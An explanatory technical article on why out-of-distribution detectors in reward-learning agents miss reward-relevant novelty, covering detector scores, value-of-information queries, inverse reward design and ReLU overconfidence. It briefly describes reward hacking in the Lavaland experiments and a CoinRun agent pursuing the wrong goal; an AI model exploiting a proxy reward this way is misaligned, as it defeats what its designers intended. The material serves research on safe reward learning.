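# Why deep out-of-distribution detectors miss novelty that matters to the reward

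## How a detector decides whether to ask

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. An agent that has learned from examples what people want, such as a household robot or a chatbot, will eventually meet a state unlike any that people judged during its training. A sensible response is to stop and ask a person, but the agent asks only if it detects that the state is new. In practice, a neural network computes a number from the state, and the agent compares that number with a fixed limit. If the number is on the familiar side of the limit, the agent carries on without alerting anyone to the new state.

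### Learning a reward from comparisons

Picking the better of two scrambled eggs is much easier than writing a formula for a good one. A reward model is a neural network that learns from such choices to score how good a state or response is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) collected the choices by showing people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of an agent's behaviour. The person marked one clip as better, called the two equal, or declined to compare them, in which case the pair was left out of the data.

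The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, every item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to a reward r gives the usual form:

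P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two clips have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If one clip's reward is higher by 1, its probability rises to about 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, to about 0.95. Training adjusts the network's weights to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all recorded pairs. Christiano and colleagues calculated a clip's reward by adding up the rewards of its individual moments. They also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. A second learning process then trains the agent to collect high predicted reward.

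Two properties of this set-up cause trouble later. Only differences in reward enter the formula, so adding 100 to every reward does not affect training. The network also returns a number for any input of the right format, and it has no separate output to indicate that it lacks data on that input.

### From input to question

The network turns the input into features, a vector of internal numbers, and its final layer turns the features into an output. The output is a single reward for a reward model, or a list of logits (one raw score per class) for a classifier. A detector computes a separate score from the features or the output and calls the input out-of-distribution (OOD) when that score crosses a threshold. The query trigger is the rule that determines from this result whether to ask a human.

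The threshold is usually set using familiar data alone, because nobody has a sample of the unfamiliar inputs the agent will meet. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) sets it so that a high fraction of in-distribution (ID) inputs pass, customarily 95%. This fixes how often the agent will ask people for help in familiar states, but it doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar states the detector will catch.

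Some triggers don't use a threshold. Christiano and colleagues drew many candidate pairs of clips, ranked them by a measure of uncertainty, and sent the top-ranked pairs to a person.

### Four scores

Most scores in use were designed for classifiers. Papers differ on whether a high score means a familiar or an unfamiliar input, so the reader has to check the sign convention in each one.

**Maximum softmax probability.** The softmax function turns logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed taking the largest of them as the score:

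MSP(x) = max over k of exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

When an input fits none of the classes well, a classifier should spread its probability over several of them, so the detector treats a low maximum class probability as a sign of novelty.

**Energy.** Liu and colleagues use the logits without normalising them:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

High energy counts as a sign of novelty. Unlike maximum softmax probability, energy depends on the overall level of the logits, not only on the gaps between them. Logits of 12 and 4 give the same maximum softmax probability as logits of 5 and −3, about 0.9997, because the gap is 8 in both cases. The energies are about −12 and −5, so energy reflects the network's weaker response to the second input. Liu and colleagues argue that training pushes energy down on the training data. But adding the same amount to every logit of an input does not change the softmax, and therefore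 does not change the usual training loss, so the loss alone does not determine the energy.

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) applies both scores to reward models by treating two responses to one prompt as the two classes. Confidence becomes the larger of the two preference probabilities, and energy becomes −log(exp r(A) + exp r(B)). The weakness of the energy score also carries over, because energy depends on the overall level of the two rewards. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, their choices don't determine what that level should be.

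**Mahalanobis distance.** Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, work with the features h(x) instead. They compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each training class and one covariance matrix S, shared by all classes, which describes how the features spread around their means. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

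D(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The matrix S⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much the training data vary along it. A step of 2 adds 1 to the score in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, but 16 where it is 0.5. A reward model has no classes, so the natural counterpart measures distance from a single mean.

**Ensemble variance.** An ensemble is a set of K models trained on the same task from different random starting weights, and sometimes on different resamplings of the data. If r̄(x) is their average reward, the variance is

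V(x) = Σₖ (rₖ(x) − r̄(x))² / (K − 1)

High variance among ensemble members suggests that the data did not settle the answer. But reward models can also differ by an arbitrary constant, which has no effect on the preferences they predict. Suppose one member gives A and B rewards of 2 and 1 while another gives 102 and 101. Their rewards are far apart, yet both predict that people prefer A with probability 0.73. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such methods, therefore adds a training term that pulls every member's rewards towards zero, a step it calls crucial and often overlooked. Another solution is to measure the variance of the predicted preference probability, where the constants cancel. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does this with ten small networks when choosing which comparison to request next.

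### Kinds of novelty

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. OOD is a broad category, and researchers divide it by what has changed.

Under covariate shift the inputs look different but the correct label for each stays the same. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, write this as a change in P(x) with P(y|x) fixed. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs undergoes covariate shift when it receives a cartoon of a cat. For text, Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, give the example of a system that has learned to tell praise from complaint in film reviews and then receives book reviews. Words such as "beautifully" still mark praise, while "movie" gives way to "book". (Their name for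 this is background shift.)

Semantic shift introduces classes absent from training. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, imagine the cat-and-dog classifier being given a picture of an aeroplane, for which it has no correct answer. Arora and colleagues give a text example in which a flight-booking system gets a request for meal vouchers.

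New inputs also differ in how far they lie from the old ones. In the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD data differ from the training data only by semantic shift, while far-OOD data also have an obvious covariate shift. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, the near-OOD images include CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other things. Close-ups of house numbers would be far-OOD. For text, *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023) uses news stories as the starting data, tweets on similar topics as near-OOD, and reviews of films, hotels and restaurants as far-OOD.

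These conventions conflict. Tweets are written so differently from news stories that they would fail OpenOOD's test for "near". *OpenAutoNLU* (2026) uses four grades for text, from unseen classes within a familiar category to gibberish. The updated benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) notes that labels alone can hardly separate near from far in ImageNet, a standard image collection with a thousand varied classes. It is safest to treat "near" and "far" as ends of a scale of resemblance.

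Whether a detector should flag covariate shift depends on its purpose. *COOkeD* (2025) counts covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution because a classifier should handle them. An agent has a similar reason not to ask about a cartoon cat if people want cartoon and photographed cats treated alike. But a reward model has no list of classes, so its detector should test whether the novelty could change which action is best, not whether the input belongs to a new class.

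Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) found in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers use several of these terms interchangeably. Roughly, novelty detection starts from one known class, open-set recognition starts from several known classes, and anomaly detection allows for some abnormal examples hidden in the training data.

### Measuring a detector

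Suppose a detector scores ten states, five ID and five OOD, with higher scores meaning more unusual. The numbers are invented.

| Score | Origin | ID states with a lower score | Agent asks if the limit is 0.60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | ID | | no |
| 0.10 | ID | | no |
| 0.15 | OOD | 2 | no |
| 0.20 | ID | | no |
| 0.35 | ID | | no |
| 0.45 | OOD | 4 | no |
| 0.55 | OOD | 4 | no |
| 0.60 | ID | | no |
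| 0.80 | OOD | 5 | yes |
| 0.90 | OOD | 5 | yes |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen OOD input as more unusual than a randomly chosen ID input. Here, the OOD state scores higher in 2 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 20 of the 25 possible pairs of an OOD state and an ID state, so the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

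FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID states, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold has to be 0.60. Three of the five OOD states fall below it, so FPR@95 is 60%. By the convention described in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), ID is the "positive" class, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts as ID.

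This agent would stay silent in most new states despite its detector's AUROC of 0.80. FPR@95 is closer to its situation because an agent has to act on one threshold at a time. Neither metric accounts for how rare new states are. If one state in a thousand is new and the threshold flags 5% of familiar ones, people will get about fifty needless questions for every new state, whether or not the detector catches it. That gives designers a reason to raise the threshold, which makes the detector miss more new states.

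### Two kinds of doubt

Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data and goes away with more, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or disagreement in the labels themselves and remains however much data is collected. If nobody has ever compared folded towels with rolled ones, a few questions may be enough to learn which people prefer. But if half of all people prefer them folded and half prefer them rolled, a million more comparisons will leave the predicted preference at 0.5.

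A single predicted probability does not separate these cases, but an ensemble can. The standard decomposition, which Li and colleagues set out, uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + mutual information

The average entropy on the right is the aleatoric part. The mutual information, which measures how much the answer depends on which member gives it, is the epistemic part. If two reward models both predict 0.5, the total entropy is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one predicts 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average prediction is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but each model's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the remaining 0.92 bits are epistemic. Asking a person would help in the second case but mostly waste time in the first.

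The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on modelling choices. *RewardUQ* explains that the Bradley-Terry model treats the reward as fixed and only the choice as random, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. Some researchers instead model the reward as random, which makes part of that uncertainty aleatoric. Errors in the ensemble also carry over into the decomposition. If two members both predict 0.99, the measured uncertainty of both kinds is almost zero, even if neither member was trained on relevant data.

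### Three questions behind one score

Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished between detecting inputs from another distribution and detecting wrong predictions. Yang and colleagues describe a similar split that later emerged in the field, between new-class detection and failure detection. New-class detection looks for inputs from classes absent from training, regardless of what the model predicts for them. Failure detection looks for the model's mistakes, so it counts an image as ID if the model classifies it correctly and as OOD if it does not. Neither method should flag a sketch of a dog that the model correctly labels "dog", even though the sketch comes from a different distribution. Only failure detection should flag a blurred photograph from the training distribution that the model misclassifies.

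An agent deciding whether to ask needs to detect when the reward is unknown, which is different from detecting when an input is new or a prediction is wrong. Suppose a robot has learned to tidy from people's comparisons of tidied rooms. New light bulbs change every image its camera takes, but they don't change what people want, so the robot has no need to ask. If people are evenly split over what to do with the towels, its prediction about any one person will be wrong half the time, but it has nothing left to learn about people in general. Now suppose it finds an urn of someone's ashes that looks much like the vases it has often moved. The reward model may give moving the urn a low score by luck, in which case the prediction is right and a failure detector should not flag it. The robot should still ask, because nothing in its training determined whether people would want the urn moved.

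None of the four scores measures this directly. Maximum softmax probability measures doubt between the available options, energy measures the overall level of the outputs, and Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the features are. Ensemble variance comes closest, if the ensemble's members disagree where training data are lacking.

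## When a new situation matters to the reward

An agent that is uncertain about the reward should ask a question only when the answer could change what it does. Two reward functions may both fit everything people told a robot during training and score a new room very differently, yet the best next step may be the same under both. Asking which is right would then waste someone's time. A state contains reward-relevant novelty when the reward functions that fit the training data differ on the best action there, and the expected loss from choosing without an answer outweighs the burden of asking.

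### The value of an answer

Let r stand for any reward function that fits the training data, weighted by how plausible it remains after training. Let Q_r(s, a) be the total reward that r assigns to taking action a in state s, including what follows from it. The expected loss from not knowing which r is right is

L(s) = average over r of [max over a of Q_r(s, a)] − max over a of [average over r of Q_r(s, a)]

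The first term is the average reward the agent would get if it were told the right reward function before choosing. The second is the best average it can get without being told. The novelty is reward-relevant when L(s) > c, where c is the penalty for asking a question, in the same units as the reward. This test needs no separate check for newness, because if the training data had settled the choice, the reward functions that fit the data would all rank the same option highest. The arbitrary constants that complicate ensemble variance also cancel, because they shift both terms by the same amount.

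Suppose a robot can take a detour or a shortcut across lava, which it has never encountered. The shortcut is worth 3 more than the detour if lava is harmless and 50 less if it is destructive, and training has left both possibilities equally plausible. Counting the detour as 0, the shortcut averages −23.5, so the robot takes the detour and gets 0 if it can't ask whether lava is harmless. With an answer, it would gain 3 half the time, so L(s) = 1.5. It should ask if asking reduces its reward by 1, and take the detour without asking if asking reduces its reward by 2. If the shortcut were worth only 0.5 more when lava is harmless, L(s) would fall to 0.25, although the robot would be just as unsure about lava.

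Decision theorists call this quantity the expected value of perfect information. It is an upper limit, because a real answer usually reveals only part of the reward function. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) defines the corresponding value of a single comparison between two actions as the expected change in the value of the current state after the agent hears the answer and updates its beliefs. *Value of Information* (2026), a framework for agents that talk to users, subtracts a penalty for asking from the value of each possible question. The agent then asks the question with the highest net value, or acts immediately if no question has a positive net value.

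Resolving some kinds of uncertainty has no value by this measure. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which studies agents that incur a penalty for observing rewards, gives the example of states the agent cannot avoid. If every route crosses the same patch of lava, the lava changes every route's score equally, so knowing its reward would not help the agent choose. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues more generally that a method aimed only at reducing uncertainty about the reward may waste questions, and it favours questions that help distinguish good policies from one another. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also considers whether an answer changes what the agent is permitted to do. An answer has no positive information value if it does not change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its later actions.

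Sometimes the agent can also act first and let the user correct the result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) scores this option by the expected net reward of acting again after the correction. This works for a badly worded email draft, but not for a robot that has already driven into lava, because the correction comes too late.

A theorem covers the case with two options. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, considers a robot that can carry out an action worth θ to a person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while the person allows it or presses the off switch. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting beats the robot's best alternative by

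min(average of max(θ, 0), average of max(−θ, 0))

This is L(s) for a choice between acting and stopping, and the lava numbers again give min(1.5, 25) = 1.5. The gain is positive whenever the robot's belief gives some weight to θ above zero and some to θ below it. (Waiting is free in this model, so c is zero.)

People make mistakes, and a robot driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. If the robot's belief about θ is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell shows that the gain from waiting becomes

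σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × P(the person overturns the robot's choice)

where π(θ) is the probability that the person allows an action worth θ, so its slope measures how sharply approval responds to real value. The formula shows what overconfidence does to the incentive to ask. As σ² shrinks towards zero the first term vanishes, leaving only the cost of human error, and acting alone comes out ahead. The calculation uses the robot's own belief, so a robot that is certain of the wrong reward function has no more reason to ask than one that is certain of the right one.

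### Four cases

A change in the input and a change in the best action can occur separately, which gives four cases.

| | Example | Do fitting reward functions disagree about the best action? | A detector of unusual inputs | The agent should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input, irrelevant to reward | New wallpaper | No | May ask | Carry on |
| New input, relevant to reward | Lava, never seen in training | Yes | Asks, if it registers the lava | Ask |
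| Familiar cues, relevant to reward | An intact toy in a box that used to hold only broken ones | Yes | Probably stays silent | Ask |
| Familiar input, irrelevant to reward | One more dirt path | No | Stays silent | Carry on |

The green wallpaper is irrelevant to whether the robot should fold or roll the towels, even if the reward depends on wall color. If every training room had white walls, a reward function that penalizes green walls fits the data perfectly well. But the walls stay green whichever action the robot takes, so the penalty applies to both and cancels when they are compared.

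This argument is incomplete, because the training data would also fit a reward function that gives more reward for folded towels in white rooms and for rolled towels in green ones. The wallpaper is irrelevant only if such functions are implausible to begin with. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because if any new detail could reverse any preference, the agent would have to ask about every new state.

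In the toy example, people taught the robot to throw out what was in the blue box, and everything in the box was broken. "Throw out what is in the box" and "throw out what is broken" fit the data equally well. Suppose the box now holds an intact toy. The robot has seen many intact toys and has seen the box every day, so a detector that checks each cue separately flags neither. The combination is out-of-distribution, but the detector may measure it as a very small change. The CoinRun agent faced the same ambiguity. It learned to run to the end of a video-game level because the coin was always there, and then the coin was moved.

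### The designer who forgot lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea of fitting reward functions into a working method. In its example, a designer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects dirt and grass, tests the robot on those, and doesn't think of lava. A robot that follows her function literally may drive through the lava.

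The method treats the function Alice wrote, called the proxy reward, as evidence about the true reward. It assumes that she is more likely to write a given proxy if the behaviour it produces in the training environment is good by her true standards. Both rewards are linear: each path has a vector φ of measured properties, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and its reward is the sum of those properties multiplied by weights w. If φ̃ is the average property vector of the paths the robot takes on the training map under Alice's proxy, Bayes' rule gives

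P(w is the true reward | proxy, training map) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of w, β measures how good a designer Alice is, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the proxies she could have written.

Suppose dirt, grass and the target have weights of 0.1, −0.2 and 1. A training path with eight dirt cells, two grass cells and a target then scores 0.8 − 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. The path contains no lava, so its score is the same whether the lava weight is 0, −10 or +10. No other path on that map contains lava either, so Z(w) doesn't depend on the lava weight. The robot therefore learns more about the other weights during training but remains exactly as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

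Z(w) is very hard to compute because each proxy in the sum requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of proxies. The other treats the behaviour the proxy produces as if it were β expert demonstrations and applies inverse reinforcement learning, a standard way to infer a reward from behaviour.

Maximising average reward would ignore the robot's uncertainty about the reward weights, because it is the same as planning with the average weights. If the lava weight is equally likely to be +10 or −10, its average is 0 and the planner would treat lava as harmless. The planner therefore samples plausible sets of weights and chooses the path with the best worst-case reward across them. In an early comparison, taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole path, probably because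 a single sampled set of weights then had to assign a low reward to only one type of terrain at a time.

A worst case also needs a reference point. If the designer happens to encode one action's properties as all zeros, that action scores 0 under every weight, and the planner will choose it unless the alternative is better under every sampled weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and found that the average properties of paths from the training map worked best. They suggest this was because the test maps usually allowed a path much like those in training.

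### Lavaland

They tested the method in Lavaland, a grid in which the robot moves in four directions. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, and compared it with the share for a robot that optimised the proxy literally.

There were four conditions. The first two gave the robot direct indicators of terrain, with randomly chosen proxies:

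- **Side effects.** The robot had an indicator for each terrain, including lava, but lava was absent from training. This is the "new and relevant" case in the table.
- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors each reported grass, dirt or target, and they always agreed in training. On the test map, lava looked like grass to the first sensor and like a target to the second. This is the case of familiar cues that come apart.

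The other two conditions had no lava indicator. Each terrain type produced 50 numbers, drawn from its own normal distribution, and the robot saw only those numbers. Alice intended rewards of +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

- **Raw observations.** A linear regression on 1,000 examples of the three known terrains predicted the reward directly from the 50 numbers.
- **Classifier features.** A classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy then gave the label its reward.

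Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in both indicator conditions. In the reward-hacking condition, it made the robot prefer targets on which the two sensors agreed, since rewards based on either sensor were equally plausible. The pattern was essentially the same with raw observations, even though nobody had given the robot a concept of lava. Every method had much more trouble with classifier features. Bar charts show the share of runs that touched lava, on a scale up to 0.4 for the indicator conditions and 0.8 for the other two.

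### Why sorting the terrain first made things worse

The classifier had only three labels, so it had to label every lava cell as dirt, grass or a target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that the literal robot did badly because at least one lava cell was fairly likely to be labeled a target. This risk grows quickly with the number of lava cells. If a map has ten and each independently has a 20% chance of being labeled a target, the chance that at least one is mislabeled this way is 89%. The planner then steers the robot toward that cell because it is designed to reach targets.

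An invented cell shows why a confidence threshold would not help. Suppose the classifier outputs probabilities instead of a single label, and gives a lava cell 90% for target and 10% for dirt. With Alice's rewards the cell scores

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91

An ordinary dirt cell scores 0.1. If the query trigger fires only when the maximum softmax probability falls below 0.8, the new cell, at 0.9, does not prompt a question to a person. The robot then heads for that cell because it scores nine times as much as the path the robot is on.

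Keeping a set of plausible reward functions would not help either if they all took the classifier's output as their input. Such a function scores the cell at 0.9 times the target weight plus 0.1 times the dirt weight. For that score to be −10 with a dirt weight of 0.1, the target weight would have to be about −11, and a robot with that weight would have avoided targets in training. Every function that fits the training data therefore gives this lava cell a favorable score. The same action is best under all of them, so L(s) is close to zero and the agent has no reason to ask. The definition still holds, but the set of reward functions no longer includes the right one.

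Using raw observations preserves uncertainty about the reward for lava. If one of the 50 numbers measures heat, and heat was near zero on all the training terrain, its weight could be strongly negative or strongly positive without affecting anything Alice saw. Plausible reward functions could therefore give lava very different rewards. A classifier trained to separate dirt, grass and targets may not use heat at all, and no later calculation on its labels could then recover it.

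Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a further reason that applies to inverse reward design. The method had to find a linear reward that matched behaviour planned on classified terrain, and also estimate how uncertain that reward was. Classification is a non-linear transformation of the observations, so finding a matching reward was much harder than with a proxy that was already linear in them.

Lavaland is better evidence for the principle than for a practical system. The method needs a prior that gives some weight to a good approximation of the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if terrain were encoded only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear function would represent the true reward well. The inference also has to solve planning problems explicitly, which is slow in complex environments. The model of Alice's mistakes is simple and leaves out systematic bias.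 No human designers took part in the experiments.

A planner that avoids everything uncertain will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. The robot in Lavaland never asks the designer about either, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be the key to doing better.

### From avoiding to asking

Some later work keeps the set of plausible rewards but doesn't ask anyone questions about them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against every proxy that is sufficiently correlated with the true reward. Other researchers added such questions to their methods.

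*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) starts from the problem that a finished reward function gives incomplete information about what its designer wants. In its example, Alice wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until her shopping agent picks the right flight, a $7 non-stop, and never notices that she left out her dislike of overnight flights. The next time, the agent buys an overnight flight. The paper's method would have asked her to choose between two reward functions, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the best flight available, but her choice of the second would have revealed how much she dislikes flying overnight.

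The method picks the question whose answer should be most informative about the true reward. In tests with simulated people, even randomly chosen small questions led, after as few as five answers, to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did. Mindermann and colleagues also tried a true reward that depended on combinations of properties. When the inference wrongly assumed a linear reward, the agent became confident and still chose badly. Questions can't make up for leaving the true reward function out of the set being considered, and the agent's uncertainty can fall even then. The method also can't learn the weight of something absent from the training environment, such as lava. It could ask about overnight flights because they were on sale during training, even though they never affected the choice.

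One remedy is to search for the missing situations before deployment. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot proposes new environments in which the designer's revised reward would be most informative. The paper tests this on a simplified driving task in which a car merges into the leftmost lane. One proposed environment was a fairly empty road with two other vehicles. A simple measure of difficulty would have rated it as easy, but the current reward made the car crash there. With 14 robotics experts as designers, the method led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the track, than choosing environments at random or by difficulty. It works best when the development environments include everything the robot will meet later, because the robot can't propose a hazard, such as lava, that nobody put in the simulator.

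*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) moves the questions into deployment. The agent collects the environments it meets into batches and asks a person each question once for every environment in the batch. It updates its belief about the reward after each answer and plans cautiously in the meantime. On a 12 × 12 grid, the earlier active method behaved almost optimally after about 50 questions but never fully identified the true reward. The batch method identified it after 30 updates with batches of five environments, and after only 10 with batches of ten.

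In the experiment closest to the lava problem, each new batch of environments introduced properties absent from earlier ones. The agent reached the best possible behaviour after about 40 updates. While it was still very unsure, cautious planning roughly halved the variance of its expected rewards, but also caused what Liampas calls "blindness to success", in which the robot stayed near its starting point and ignored safe, well-rewarded routes. People also have to do substantial work, because a question about a batch of ten environments needs ten answers. Asking for one overall answer per batch saved effort, but the agent's belief then failed to settle on a reward.

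This agent has no detector. It makes a fixed number of queries per batch, whether or not anything new has appeared, and only after it has been through that batch's environments. A program with access to the true reward answers the queries. The "new" properties also have weights from the start, though the properties' values are zero until their batch arrives. The agent therefore already has an uncertain weight for each new property when it appears, an advantage that the robot facing the lava cell labelled "target" does not have.

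## High confidence far from the training data

The lava cell that a classifier labelled "target" with 90% confidence was an invented example, but something similar must happen in ReLU networks, which are very common. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that when an input moves far enough from the training data, in almost any direction, the classifier's confidence in one of its classes approaches 100%. A detector based on maximum softmax probability will therefore rate these distant inputs as the most familiar.

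### Why confidence grows with distance

A ReLU network alternates linear layers with rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. For a given input, each unit is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so all its layers collapse into one formula:

f(x) = Vx + a

Here f(x) is the list of logits, V is a matrix with one row per class, and a is a list of constants. The points where some unit switches divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own V and a, which makes f piecewise affine. Convolutions, skip connections and the usual kinds of pooling preserve this property, so the argument applies to many standard image classifiers.

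As a number α grows, the scaled input αx moves outwards along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it. A ray that has left a region therefore can't return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.

In that last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is row k of V. Let m be the class with the largest vₖ·x. Its lead over any other class j is

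α(vₘ·x − vⱼ·x) + (aₘ − aⱼ)

The first bracket is positive and doesn't depend on α, so the lead grows in proportion to α. The softmax confidence in class m is

1 / (1 + sum over the other classes j of exp(−lead over j))

and it tends to 1 as the leads grow. If there are ten classes and the lead over each of the other nine is 0.5 per unit of distance, confidence is 0.45 at distance 4 and 0.9996 at distance 20.

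The theorem requires that V has no two identical rows in any region. If the top two classes had identical rows, the gap between their logits would stay fixed and confidence might stop at one half. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine this in a normally trained network unless the output is constant in that region, which can happen if every unit in some layer is off. The words "almost any direction" exclude the rare directions in which two different rows tie exactly.

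A common remedy for overconfidence is to divide all the logits by a constant, called the temperature. Here, dividing by it only increases the distance from the training data at which confidence becomes extreme.

### The same argument for a reward

A reward model with this architecture has a single output, so V has one row, and far enough along a ray the reward is a straight-line function of distance. Suppose the slope is 0.5, the constant is 0, and the alternative is a familiar response with a reward of 0. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the remote response a 0.73 probability of being preferred at distance 2 and 0.993 at distance 10, although nobody has compared responses at either distance.

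The identical-rows condition becomes a requirement that the slope isn't zero. A slope of −0.5 would give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.007, which are just as confident but less dangerous, because training pushes the agent towards high predicted reward and so along directions where the slope is positive. An ensemble helps only if its members' slopes differ.

### Measured confidence

Hein and colleagues trained classifiers on four image collections and recorded the average highest class probability on various inputs, including noise images. The noise images were slightly blurred versions of either random pixels or training images with their pixels shuffled.

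| Training images | Own test images | Unrelated image sets | Noise | Noise tuned to raise confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.99 | 0.49 to 0.82 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.98 | 0.72 to 0.73 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

A classifier that spread its probability evenly would score 0.10 on the first three rows and 0.01 on the last. The CIFAR-10 network was more confident about noise than about any of the unrelated photographs, and its FPR@95 on noise was 82%. The digit classifier's confidence, however, separated noise from digits almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. The theorem applies to very large distances, and at moderate distances confidence can be high or low.

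For the last column, a search changed each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to maximize the network's confidence. The resulting images still look like noise to a person.

Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum and so an image can't move outwards forever. They tested how much this matters by multiplying random noise by a growing factor until confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for the digit classifier and between 8 and 28 for the others. They then forced the pixels back into the valid range. At least 98.7% of the images still got more than 95% confidence, so the limits on pixel values gave little protection against images made this way.

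### Networks whose confidence fades

An older design, the radial basis function (RBF) network, has the opposite behaviour. Its logits are

fₖ(x) = sum over training points i of wₖᵢ × exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Each training point contributes a bump that fades with distance at a rate set by γ. Far from all of them, every logit is close to 0 and the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues prove that every class probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

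r² ≥ (1/γ) × log(W / log(1 + Kε))

where W is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. For ten classes with γ = 1, W = 100 and ε = 0.01, every class gets between 9% and 11% beyond a distance of about 2.6. High confidence far away is therefore a consequence of the architecture, not of learning from examples in general.

### What normalisation layers change

Current transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain layers that the theorem doesn't cover. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a vector of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling the vector barely changes the result. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note that everything after such a layer stays bounded, so confidence can't tend to exactly 1. Batch normalisation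 doesn't have this effect because it rescales inputs using statistics from the training data, so a remote input can still come out very large.

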